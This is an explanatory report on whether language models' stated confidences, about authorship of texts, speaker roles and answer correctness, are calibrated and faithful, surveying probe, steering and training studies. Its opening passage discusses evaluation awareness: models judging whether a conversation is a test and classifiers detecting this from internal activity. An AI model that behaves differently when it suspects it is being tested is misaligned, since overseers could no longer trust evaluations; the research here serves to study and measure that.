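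It may be reasonable for a model to give a higher probability of a test when the stakes are high, but the right probability also depends on how common tests are. Suppose a model labels 85% of tests and 20% of real conversations as tests. In the mix of tests and real conversations that Li and colleagues used, 84% of the conversations it labels as tests would be tests. If only one conversation in a thousand is a test, the figure falls to 0.4%. A model in ordinary use has no access to the true rate, so its prior is largely a guess.

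Researchers also can't treat a model's silence about a possibility as a stated probability of zero. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), more than 93.9% of the responses from each of six models contained no sign that the model suspected a test, but a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the models' internal activity. However, the classifier may have relied on differences in topic and format that the models never connected with being tested.

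### Recognising its own writing

Early results conflict on whether models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models had some ability to tell their own texts from those of people and other models, and that models that were better at this also tended to prefer their own texts. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues (2024) used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition, because the models picked whichever answer they rated best. A model that prefers its own style could therefore pass a self-recognition test by choosing the text it prefers.

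A model may also favour the answer "me" or "not me" regardless of who wrote the text. G.'s experiments with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct show how this bias differs from recognition. The model read 20 summaries it had written and 20 written by people, and G. measured the token probability of the answer "Me". G. then repeated the test while pushing the model's internal activity along a direction associated with uncertainty about the next word.

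| Condition | "Me" for its own summaries | "Me" for human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Strong push towards low uncertainty | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Strong push towards high uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The difference between the two columns measures recognition. The pushes changed how readily the model claimed a text and eliminated that difference. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Ackerman and colleagues could make a smaller Llama model claim or deny writing arbitrary texts in a similar way.

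Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found that models could hardly recognize who had written a text and strongly favored certain models when guessing. Ten models each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, and every model judged all of them. When asked whether they had written a text themselves, the models were right on average 82% of the time for the short texts and 72% for the longer ones, while always answering "no" would have been right 90% of the time. When they had to choose the writer from a list of all ten models, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about what guessing would give. They chose GPT or Claude models at least 94% of the time, although those models had written only 40% of the texts.

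GPT-4.1 named itself as the author every time. It was therefore right only about its own texts, and its answers contained no information about who wrote which text.

GPT-5 almost always denied authorship. In one explanation, it wrote that claiming a text without being certain was a bad idea. That is a rule about when to claim a text, and it doesn't reveal the probability the model assigned to having written it. A model that assigns 40% to having written one text and 2% to having written another will answer "no" to both. Bai and colleagues recorded only the labels, so the yes-or-no test could have missed weak recognition.

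Results from the list are harder to explain away, because even slight evidence for the right name should tip the choice. But the test also depends on whether a model can identify itself by name. GPT-5 once ruled out "gpt-5" on the grounds that no such model had been released. It gave itself a prior of zero, so no resemblance in style could have changed its answer. The results are also dated. In the company test by Desai and colleagues, the much newer Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for almost every text from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

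A model's internal activity may reflect whether it wrote a text even when its answers do not. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes a classifier that used this activity to separate a model's own news summaries from human ones, but the classifier made the judgement, not the model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) shows that models become more certain about the next word when they are continuing their own output. They can also report that someone else has inserted words into their reply, but this depends on a separate mechanism that operates only when the model is about to make the judgement. A model's explicit denial that it wrote something may therefore be a poor measure of the signal that affects its predictions.

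### Who said that word?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six open models on pairs of words. In some pairs the user supplied both words, and in others the model made up the second. The model then had to identify who had supplied the second word and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

When asked straight away, the models always recognised the words they had made up. When asked after a block of pairs, without feedback on their answers, they answered "the user" for 76% of the user's words and 62% of their own. This mostly reflects a preference for answering "the user", with only a slight ability to recognise whose words they were.

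Confidence ratings were also almost useless after the delay. Once Ranjan and colleagues controlled for the model and the conditions, the ratings were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and they depended far more on which model was answering. Telling Llama 3.3 70B after each answer whether it was right made it better at attributing words in the shorter conversations, but its confidence then tended to be higher when it was wrong.

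These models are much weaker than today's best. The experimenters also left the context length at the software's default, so the earlier words of some long conversations may not have reached the model.

### Quotations and characters in novels

Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models short quotations and asked them to name each author. One of their two collections contains 7,964 quotations, divided equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. The researchers matched the four groups for fame, using the number of Google results for each name. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author for 25% to 27% of these quotations. Both were about 10 percentage points more accurate for White men than for any other group.

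The gap also appeared when the prompt asked only for the context in which a quotation was written. GPT-5.1 named no author for 47% of quotations by White men and 64% of those by Black women. Berman and colleagues then added a list of example authors, including the right one, to the prompt. With the list, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author for less than 5% of quotations in every group. This suggests that it had mostly left out authors it could not identify or could identify only with low confidence, although the list may also have made authorship seem more relevant. A gap remained for Llama 4 Maverick, which failed to name the right author for 15% of quotations by White men and 26% of those by Black women.

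Asking for a probability would help to distinguish a model that can't identify the author from one that can but leaves the name out of its answer. Berman and colleagues recorded only whether the answer contained the right name, a wrong name or no name.

Speakers in novels are easier to identify, because the surrounding text provides most of the evidence and the cast is limited. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel and Attali, 2026) used a smaller language model that reads a long passage and assigns many quotations to their speakers together. It correctly attributed 94.5% of quotations in a collection of more than 35,000 from 22 English novels. That average doesn't show which attributions are doubtful. The odds should be close to certainty for a line that ends "said Emma" and lower for the ninth unmarked line in a quarrel between three people.

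### Why roles are harder than names

If Ames wrote a letter, Brandt did not, unless they wrote it together. Character labels rarely exclude one another in this way, and the experimenter chooses them.

Suppose a model judges whether a line of dialogue belongs to a hero, a villain or a bystander. The line fits the three in the ratio 3 : 5 : 2, and the model starts with equal priors, so it gives the villain 50%. The experimenter then replaces "villain" with two kinds of villain, "schemer" and "thug", which fit the line equally well. The line hasn't changed, so the probabilities of these two should still add up to 50%.

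| Label | Fit | Three labels | Four labels, equal priors | Four labels, villain's prior divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 3 | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Villain | 5 | 50% | – | – |
| Schemer | 5 | – | 33% | 25% |
| Thug | 5 | – | 33% | 25% |
| Bystander | 2 | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| All villains | | 50% | 67% | 50% |

If the model gives each of the four labels an equal prior, villains gain 17 points just because the list has more words for them. The model can avoid this by dividing the villain's original prior between the two subtypes. The villains' total then stays at 50%, even if the line fits one subtype better. If the fit is 8 for the schemer and 2 for the thug, the average is still 5, and the two get 40% and 10%.

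This works only if every villain is either a schemer or a thug, and none is both. If some villains are neither, the probabilities for the two labels should add up to less than 50%. If some are both, the probabilities can add up to more, and forcing the whole list to sum to 100% would distort them.

G.'s characters overlap in this way. When Llama played a pirate, its average probability of claiming the dragon's summaries as its own was 0.97. When it played the dragon, its probability for those summaries was at least as high, so the two probabilities add up to at least 1.94. The overlap was lopsided, because as the dragon it claimed the pirate's summaries with a probability of only 0.30. These probabilities come from separate conversations in which the model played different characters, so they are not one reader's odds over a list of possible authors, and dividing them by their total would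 not change that.

Speakers can also hide their role or character on purpose. A tester who imitates an ordinary user is trying to mislead the model, and the better the imitation, the closer the odds should be to the prior. When a villain pretends to be kind, a model's odds may be accurate for how the character sounds but not for what the character is really like, unless the prompt specifies which one to estimate.

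Sometimes the right answer to "Did you write this?" depends entirely on what "you" means. The same Llama model wrote the summaries for all of G.'s characters. If "you" means the model, the answer is always yes, and the 0.05 it gave for the pirate's summaries was a bad mistake. If "you" means the Assistant, the answer for those summaries is no, and 0.05 was a good forecast. Similarly, Shakespeare wrote "To thine own self be true", but Polonius says it in *Hamlet*.

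In a game such as Werewolf, players are dealt roles from a fixed list before play begins, so researchers can check a model's odds on a player's role against the cards. Characters in a novel aren't assigned roles this way. If a character betrays the hero in one chapter and rescues her in another, readers may never agree on whether he is a villain, and without an agreed answer, a stated 70% can't be well or badly calibrated. The stated 70% is still faithful if the model treats him as 70% likely to be a villain when it continues the story, and unfaithful otherwise.

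## Where does a stated confidence come from inside the model?

When a model writes "Brandt, 70%", it generates the 70 the same way it generates any other word. Researchers studying where such numbers come from have almost always used factual questions, such as trivia and school mathematics, because these have clear right answers. Their findings apply to authorship only to the extent that naming a writer is like answering a trivia question.

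### Four early studies and why they disagree

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state a confidence along with its answers to arithmetic problems. The training target was GPT-3's own success rate on each type of problem, and its stated confidence remained fairly well calibrated when the problems changed. So a model can learn to state useful probabilities, but it can do this just by recognising which kinds of question are hard. A model that did this for authorship would state low confidence for every short forum comment and high confidence for every long essay, regardless of whom it named as the author.

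Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead showed a model its own answer, asked whether the answer was true, and took the probability the model gave the token "True" as its confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) note in *Know When You're Wrong* that this confidence became much better calibrated when the prompt contained more examples.

Tian and colleagues (2023) tested chat models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which reinforces the replies people prefer. They found that stated confidence could be better calibrated than estimates of the models' token probabilities, according to *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026). *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) adds that the stated confidence was still too high when the prompt was simple. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of asking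 models for their confidence, and most of the scores were between 80 and 100.

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Kadavath and colleagues did not ask for a number, Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities, and Xiong and colleagues compared stated numbers with the truth. If a model is right 60% of the time, states 80% confidence and has token probabilities of 95%, its stated confidence is more accurate than its token probabilities but still 20 points too high. Kim and Kang showed that which measure is better can also depend on the prompt.

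### Where calibration stands now

Some small models still state almost the same number every time. Cacioli found that Gemma 3 4B gave close to the maximum confidence for 98% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57% were right. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554.

Ferdous had Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that can read images, identify food in photographs. Severely darkening the photographs cut its accuracy from 99% to 22% but lowered its average stated confidence by only 3 points. Ferdous concludes that the model's token probabilities detect its mistakes far better than its stated confidence does, but the AUROC of 0.92 for token probability on the clear photographs depends on a single answer, because the model made only one mistake in 100. On the severely darkened photographs, where it made 78 mistakes,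 the AUROC was 0.62 for token probability and 0.68 for stated confidence.

Larger models do better, though not always by much. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested eight models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on four sets of questions. The AUROC of their stated confidence ranged from 0.51 to 0.77. Claude Fable 5.2's confidence in the names of authors had a higher AUROC, about 0.88, probably in part because some of its wrong answers were easy to anticipate.

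### Training for likelihood and training for reward

Xie, Liu and Yao argue that the reliability of a model's confidence depends on what its training rewards. Suppose a model receives many letters that it cannot tell apart, of which Ames wrote 70% and Brandt 30%. In pre-training and in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce example answers, the aim is to give the correct next word a high probability. If the model gives "Ames" a token probability of q and "Brandt" the rest, its average log loss is:

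−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = 0.7, so the token probability matches the true frequency. Reinforcement learning can instead give the model a reward of 1 for each right answer. The average reward is then:

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest when q = 1, so the model learns to answer "Ames" every time. Its token probability then no longer reflects that Brandt wrote three of every ten letters.

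Xie, Liu and Yao tested their argument by training Qwen3-4B further in three ways, including GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows averages over seven sets of questions.

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
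| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning did best by far. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the table shows that calibration error fell under both. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between an overconfident model's accuracy and its confidence. That could explain most of the fall under GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the error fell by 2.8, but only about two-thirds of the fall under DPO. The starting model had already gone through GRPO, so the experiment has no comparison model without reinforcement learning.

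The confidence in this experiment is a token probability, such as the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" when the model is prompted to judge whether an answer is correct. The argument applies less directly to a percentage the model writes out, such as "70%", because rewarding right answers doesn't specifically train a model to write accurate percentages or to write 100%.

### Rewarding calibrated reports

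Developers can also reward the stated number itself. In a method called RLCR, a model writes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and receives this reward, where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

z − (c − z)²

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, and it is then p². For the letters by Ames and Brandt, "Ames, 70%" gets an average reward of 0.49, "Ames, 100%" gets 0.40 and "Brandt, 30%" gets 0.09. The model therefore does best by naming the more likely author and stating the true probability. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that accuracy and calibration can still conflict during training, because improving each one changes the model in a different direction.

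Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, compared RLCR with two alternatives. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions that require combining several facts, then tested it on new questions of the same kind.

| Source of the confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, after rewards for right answers only | 0.523 | 0.376 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.596 | 0.100 |
| Separate estimator | 0.757 | 0.087 |

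The model in the first row was right 62% of the time. If it was overconfident throughout, a calibration error of 0.376 means its average stated confidence was almost 100%. RLCR removed most of the calibration error but only slightly improved how well the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues trained a second language model, the estimator, to read the question and the full reply and predict whether the answer is right. Its higher AUROC shows that the text contains signs of error that the stated confidence doesn't reflect. This doesn't show that the first model had detected those signs, because the estimator learned them from an answer key.

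RLCR also needs an answer key, so it trains a model for calibration rather than faithfulness. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train for faithfulness. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question, measured how often the other samples agreed with each answer, and added a matching phrase such as "likely" or "very likely". They then fine-tuned the model on these answers. A model that names Brandt in about 60% of its samples would learn to call Brandt "likely", regardless of who wrote the letter.

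The score for how well the phrases match the samples is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 for no relationship. In three models, the best version of the method raised this score from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79. Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points in the one model where this was checked.

Cacioli also sampled ten answers to each question, but set the target confidence by how many were correct, so a model that gave the same wrong answer all ten times would learn to state 5% despite being perfectly consistent. After this training, Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but nearly all its stated confidences were either 5% or 95%. Answers given at 5% were right 22% of the time, and those at 95% were right 77%. Accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 points.

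An earlier attempt failed because Cacioli had left out the questions on which the model's most frequent answer was wrong. Almost all the remaining confidence targets were high, so the model learned to be confident about everything. A developer who trained a model only on letters whose authors it could identify would probably get the same result.

### Before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model will answer a question correctly from the probability that the answer it has just given is right. For a letter, the two prompts would be "How likely are you to identify the writer?" and "You named Brandt. How likely is that to be right?" The second probability can reflect what the model found while reasoning.

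Training can affect the two differently. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, measuring confidence by how strongly the model favoured particular next tokens, without asking for a number. Before any reasoning, the version trained by reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.32, so it tended to be more confident about problems it would get wrong. This measure used only the first token of the reply, so it may reflect how the reply would begin more than how hard the problem was.

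The version trained with reinforcement learning had the most useful confidence after reasoning. Li, Du and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. When they counted only the most confident tenth of the solutions, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 62.8%. For the version trained on worked solutions, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't make every measure of confidence worse. A model that reasons at length before naming an author may be better at judging its answer afterwards than at predicting beforehand whether it will be right.

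### What a model's activations contain

Researchers can check whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, contain information about its mistakes. They train a probe, usually a simple linear formula, to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. In Cacioli's untrained Gemma model, where the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, probes reached between 0.62 and 0.84. The best probe used activations from the middle of the network at the last token of the answer.

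Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found information inside a small Qwen model about how likely it was to answer correctly, even when the prompt never mentioned confidence. They had the model answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict how often it would be right. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual success rate.

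Stated confidence can contain about as much information as a probe. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a model trained to forecast events, for which a probe and the stated confidence had almost identical AUROCs (0.756 and 0.758). But the stated numbers were too high. Forecasts at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those at 75% came true 44% of the time. The calibration error was 0.093 for the stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe.

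This comparison favours the probe, because its training included fitting its output to real outcomes. Converting the stated 93% to 70% and the stated 75% to 44% might remove much of the difference. But the probe also stayed better calibrated on questions from two new sources, where such a conversion might no longer work.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) suggests why stated confidence can miss errors that a probe detects. In the task it describes, stated confidence worked like a yes-or-no check on whether the output looked plausible, while probes could detect that an earlier step had used corrupted input. If the same is true of authorship questions, a model might be confident about Brandt because Brandt is a plausible author for the letter, even if it misread the clues that led to the name.

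A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers need to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### A stored assessment

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question and its earlier answer, then asked how confident it was, without letting it reason first. The model might assess the answer only when it reaches this request, or it might form an assessment as it finishes the answer and retrieve it later.

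Researchers can distinguish the two possibilities because a language model processing one token cannot use later ones. When Gemma processes the line break directly after the answer, it has no information that a request for confidence is coming, so any assessment at that point must have formed without the request.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues changed a model's stated confidence by editing its activations at the line break. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence raised the confidence the model later stated, and adding the opposite pattern lowered it. Adding the patterns one token later had no effect. They also took a question whose answer the model had been sure of and replaced its line-break activations with those from a question on which the model had been unsure. The model then stated a lower confidence in the first answer, although the words of that question and answer had not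 changed.

A further experiment tested the line break's role by replacing the activations for the words of the answer with an uninformative average. The model's confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues then blocked connections between parts of the text. Blocking the model's access to the line break when it stated its confidence changed the first token of its response in about 21% of cases. Blocking access to the question and answer changed that token in about 10%, the same as a control. This fits with the model retrieving a stored assessment, but the 21% effect is modest and appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer prompt, the information apparently also travelled through the words in between. The researchers consider retrieval the main mechanism in these tests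 but probably not the only one.

The stored assessment contains information beyond how probable the answer's words were. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers found similar patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers, although in Magistral the information was also spread across the reasoning.

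If authorship works the same way, a model that names Brandt has already assessed that answer before anyone asks for a probability. It is less clear what happens if the prompt asks for probabilities for Ames, Brandt and Cole together, because the model has not yet given an answer to assess.

### Separate directions for being right and sounding sure

A stored assessment can still be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Miao and Ungar trained one probe to predict how often a model would be right and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space, and its output rises as the activations move in that direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the Qwen model, the cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04.

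Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately. The cosine between the two directions is weak evidence for this on its own, because activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

Two probes at right angles can also give matching readings. Suppose one probe reads only the first of two activations and the other reads only the second. If those activations always rise and fall together, so do the readings. If w₁ and w₂ are the two directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the readings vary together according to:

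covariance of the readings = w₁ᵀΣw₂

The cosine depends on w₁ᵀw₂, which leaves out Σ.

Miao and Ungar also took the difference between a model's average activations at high and low confidence, and compared it with the same difference for high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, without solving the problem, the two differences were slightly aligned, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. So asking for an author's name and a probability in one reply might give a less accurate probability than asking in two steps. But the models tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the test with authorship.

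Their clearest evidence comes from changing the model's activations. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 45%. Adding a high-confidence pattern to the activations raised this to 86%, and subtracting it lowered it to 18%. Patterns taken from mathematics problems also worked on trivia questions. These models therefore have something like a general control for how high a confidence they state. Turning it up might change "Brandt, 45%" to "Brandt, 86%" without any new evidence about who wrote the letter.

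### Does confidence affect what a model does?

A stated confidence has little to reflect if the model's confidence doesn't affect its other behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for such an effect in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models decline to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It then saw the same questions with a fifth option, which let it abstain to avoid an error.

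GPT-4o chose the fifth option, abstaining, 57% of the time. The token probability of its original answer, corrected for overconfidence, predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when the corrected probability was about 77%.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B, which normally abstained on 28% of questions. Shifting the activations strongly towards low confidence raised the abstention rate to 66.5%, and shifting them strongly towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

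However, they had built the high-confidence pattern by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with questions on which that preference was weak. The pattern may therefore partly represent a preference for answering, and it would not be surprising if adding it made the model answer more often. The researchers estimate that two-thirds of the effect worked through changes in confidence, but their measure of confidence included the probability of the abstain option, which is almost the same as the behaviour they wanted to explain.

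The push also used a pattern based on token probabilities, so it didn't test whether stated confidence affects behaviour. But stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. The correlation between the two kinds of confidence was only 0.3 to 0.4.

In a later study by Kumaran, each model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, it received its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

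Such a gap could arise even if stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model gives the user every answer it rates above 50% and withholds the rest. Its confidence then perfectly predicts which answers it gives, but not which answers are right, because four in ten of the answers rated 60% are wrong.

To address this objection, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. In models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49). This supports the idea that stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. This inference assumes that token probability captures nearly all of the model's evidence about being right. That is doubtful for reasoning models, because stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability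 did in four of the seven comparisons involving them.

The model's activations suggest the same thing. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the line break after the answer predicted whether the model would later withhold its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but it predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. Changing the activations along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer.

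A stated "Brandt, 70%" might therefore predict whether the model will name Brandt as the author better than it predicts whether Brandt wrote the letter. The number could be poorly calibrated and still be partly faithful, because it would match something the model does.

### One answer and many writers

Nearly all this research is about a single probability, the chance that one answer is right. A distribution over writers contains more information, because two models can have the same confidence in Brandt and still differ on the other writers. Suppose both give Brandt 60%, but one gives the other 40% to Ames and the other gives it to Cole. In the earlier example, Ames, Brandt and Cole write "whilst" 10%, 80% and 50% of the time, so averaging over writers would give the word a probability of 52% in the first model and 68% in the second.

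A model can be well calibrated about its answers without comparing any writers. Fable 5.2's accuracy, for example, was 80% on published reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% on the rest. If it had stated those percentages as its confidence, it would have been well calibrated on both groups. A probe could find that confidence in the model's activations, and the model could use it to decide when to answer, even if it assigned no probability to the people it didn't name.

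The assessment that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found is also specific to one answer. If the model had written "Ames" instead of "Brandt", the activations after the name would presumably have held an assessment of Ames. A researcher could collect an assessment for each candidate, but nothing in the mechanism would make them add up to 1.

Token probabilities for lettered options come closer to what an authorship question requires. If A, B and C stand for Ames, Brandt and Cole, the model assigns a probability to each option, and these can form a distribution over the three candidates. But this distribution over answers can differ from the model's belief about who wrote the text. In the example with 70% of letters by Ames, a model trained only to answer correctly would put nearly all its probability on A, even if it continued the letters as though Brandt might well have written them.

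## Do the stated odds follow the rules of probability?

If a model has a posterior over possible writers and reports it accurately, its stated probabilities will follow the rules of probability. Researchers can check this without knowing who wrote anything, by comparing the model's answers with one another. The best current models follow the rules closely when the prompt contains all the evidence. Older and smaller models often break them, and so do some current ones. The main experiments used forecasts, games, invented records and a few hidden facts about people, such as someone's job. None had models judge who wrote an unsigned text.

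### What a posterior has to satisfy

Suppose that exactly one of Ames, Brandt and Cole wrote a letter. Their probabilities must add up to one:

P(Ames) + P(Brandt) + P(Cole) = 1

Subgroups must add up to their group. If Brandt and Cole are women and Ames is a man, then:

P(a woman wrote it) = P(Brandt) + P(Cole)

The law of total probability extends this to claims that are merely more likely for some candidates than for others. If X is the claim that the writer lived in London, then:

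P(X) = the sum over writers of P(writer) × P(X | writer)

Irrelevant order must not matter. If one person wrote two undated letters, a model that reads both should reach the same conclusion whichever comes first:

P(Brandt | letter 1, letter 2) = P(Brandt | letter 2, letter 1)

This doesn't apply to the words within a letter, because their order is evidence about the writer.

A changed prior must shift the answer by the right amount. Suppose a researcher tells a model that a letter comes from a box in which Brandt wrote half the letters and Ames the other half, and the model gives Brandt 80%. Those are odds of 4 to 1, and since the prior odds were even, the text must have supplied the whole factor of 4. The researcher then says that Brandt wrote only one letter in ten. The text hasn't changed, so:

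posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1 ÷ 9) × 4 = 4 ÷ 9

Odds of 4 to 9 equal a probability of 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%. A model that lowers its answer only to 70% has made only a small part of the adjustment the new prior requires.

New evidence must multiply the odds by its own likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | Brandt) ÷ P(evidence | Ames)

In the example from the start of the report, the odds were 2.4 to 1 in favor of Brandt over Ames, and Brandt was eight times as likely as Ames to write "whilst" rather than "while". If the next word is "whilst", the odds in favor of Brandt rise to about 19 to 1.

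Finally, the expected posterior must equal the present one. A reader can't know in advance that the next clue will favour Brandt, because anyone who knew that should already have raised Brandt's probability:

the sum over possible evidence of P(evidence) × P(Brandt | evidence) = P(Brandt)

The probability that Brandt wrote the text is 57%. The next word has a 58% chance of being "whilst", which would raise that probability to 79%, and a 42% chance of being "while", which would lower it to 27%. The average of these two results, weighted by the chance of each word, is again 57%. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

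### Do the probabilities add up?

An early test was by Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, half of them about the weather and half about politics. One pair was whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold. The models judged each event and several combinations separately, which allowed checks like this one:

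P(rainy) + P(cold but not rainy) − P(rainy or cold) = 0

All four models broke rules of probability, and their errors followed a pattern known from human judgement. When a check added and subtracted the same number of terms, the result was near zero on average. When it added more terms than it subtracted, the result was too high, and the error grew with the number of extra terms. The larger models erred less, but all four are now far behind the best models.

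Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a simpler check on a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For example, one sentence might support another, contradict it or do neither. They asked the model whether a label was right and, separately, whether it was not right.

The model's stated probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to one, but their sum was off by 0.12 on average. With the model's token probabilities for "yes" and "no", the average error was 0.29. In 196 of 480 pairs, the token probabilities favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. Token probabilities are therefore not always a more coherent guide to what a model believes than the numbers it states.

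Models' answers are much more consistent with each other when the questions are asked in the same conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who gives Ames 60% and Brandt 50%, when only one of them can have written the letter, should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Ames wrote it and 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if Brandt did. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and pay back at most $1.

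Three models answered 30 sets of forecasting questions. When each question was asked in a separate conversation, more than half of the answers were open to such bets for almost every combination of model and rule. In a shared conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Some newer models give fairly consistent probabilities even across separate conversations. Potash tested whether models follow the law of total probability by comparing direct probabilities with calculated ones. One group of questions concerned a hidden fact about a speaker, such as whether a news source was careful or careless, judging by its past reports. The calculated figure was the average of the answers that would follow for a careful source and a careless one, weighted by the probability of each. Over all the groups of questions, the direct and calculated figures differed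 by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

Weaker models had trouble when a claim had several linked parts and the prompt described the sources' reliability only in words. On those questions, the average gap was 0.64 in log odds for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5, or about 15 and 19 percentage points near even odds. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

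Estimates for groups of people are inconsistent in a similar way. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* describes a test in which frontier models made estimates for a whole population and for smaller and smaller parts of it. The estimates for the parts often didn't add up to the estimate for the whole. When the models answered as particular kinds of people, combining the estimates for the parts often gave a total closer to real survey data than the direct estimate. The models seem to have information about subgroups that they don't use when estimating for the whole group. If the same is true of writers, a model might better judge whether a nurse wrote a comment by considering younger and older nurses separately.

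### Does a new prior move the answer?

The base-rate test comes from an experiment that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. Their subjects read a short description of a man and judged whether he was an engineer or a lawyer. Some learned that the description came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others that it came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The task resembles an authorship question because subjects had to weigh how well the man fit each profession against how common that profession was in the group.

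People give the base rate too little weight. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, the average answer was 68% when the group had 70 engineers and 52% when it had 30. Someone who answers 68% in the first case should answer about 28% in the second. Different people saw each version, and averages don't follow the odds formula exactly, but these two facts can hardly explain the 24-point gap between 52% and 28%.

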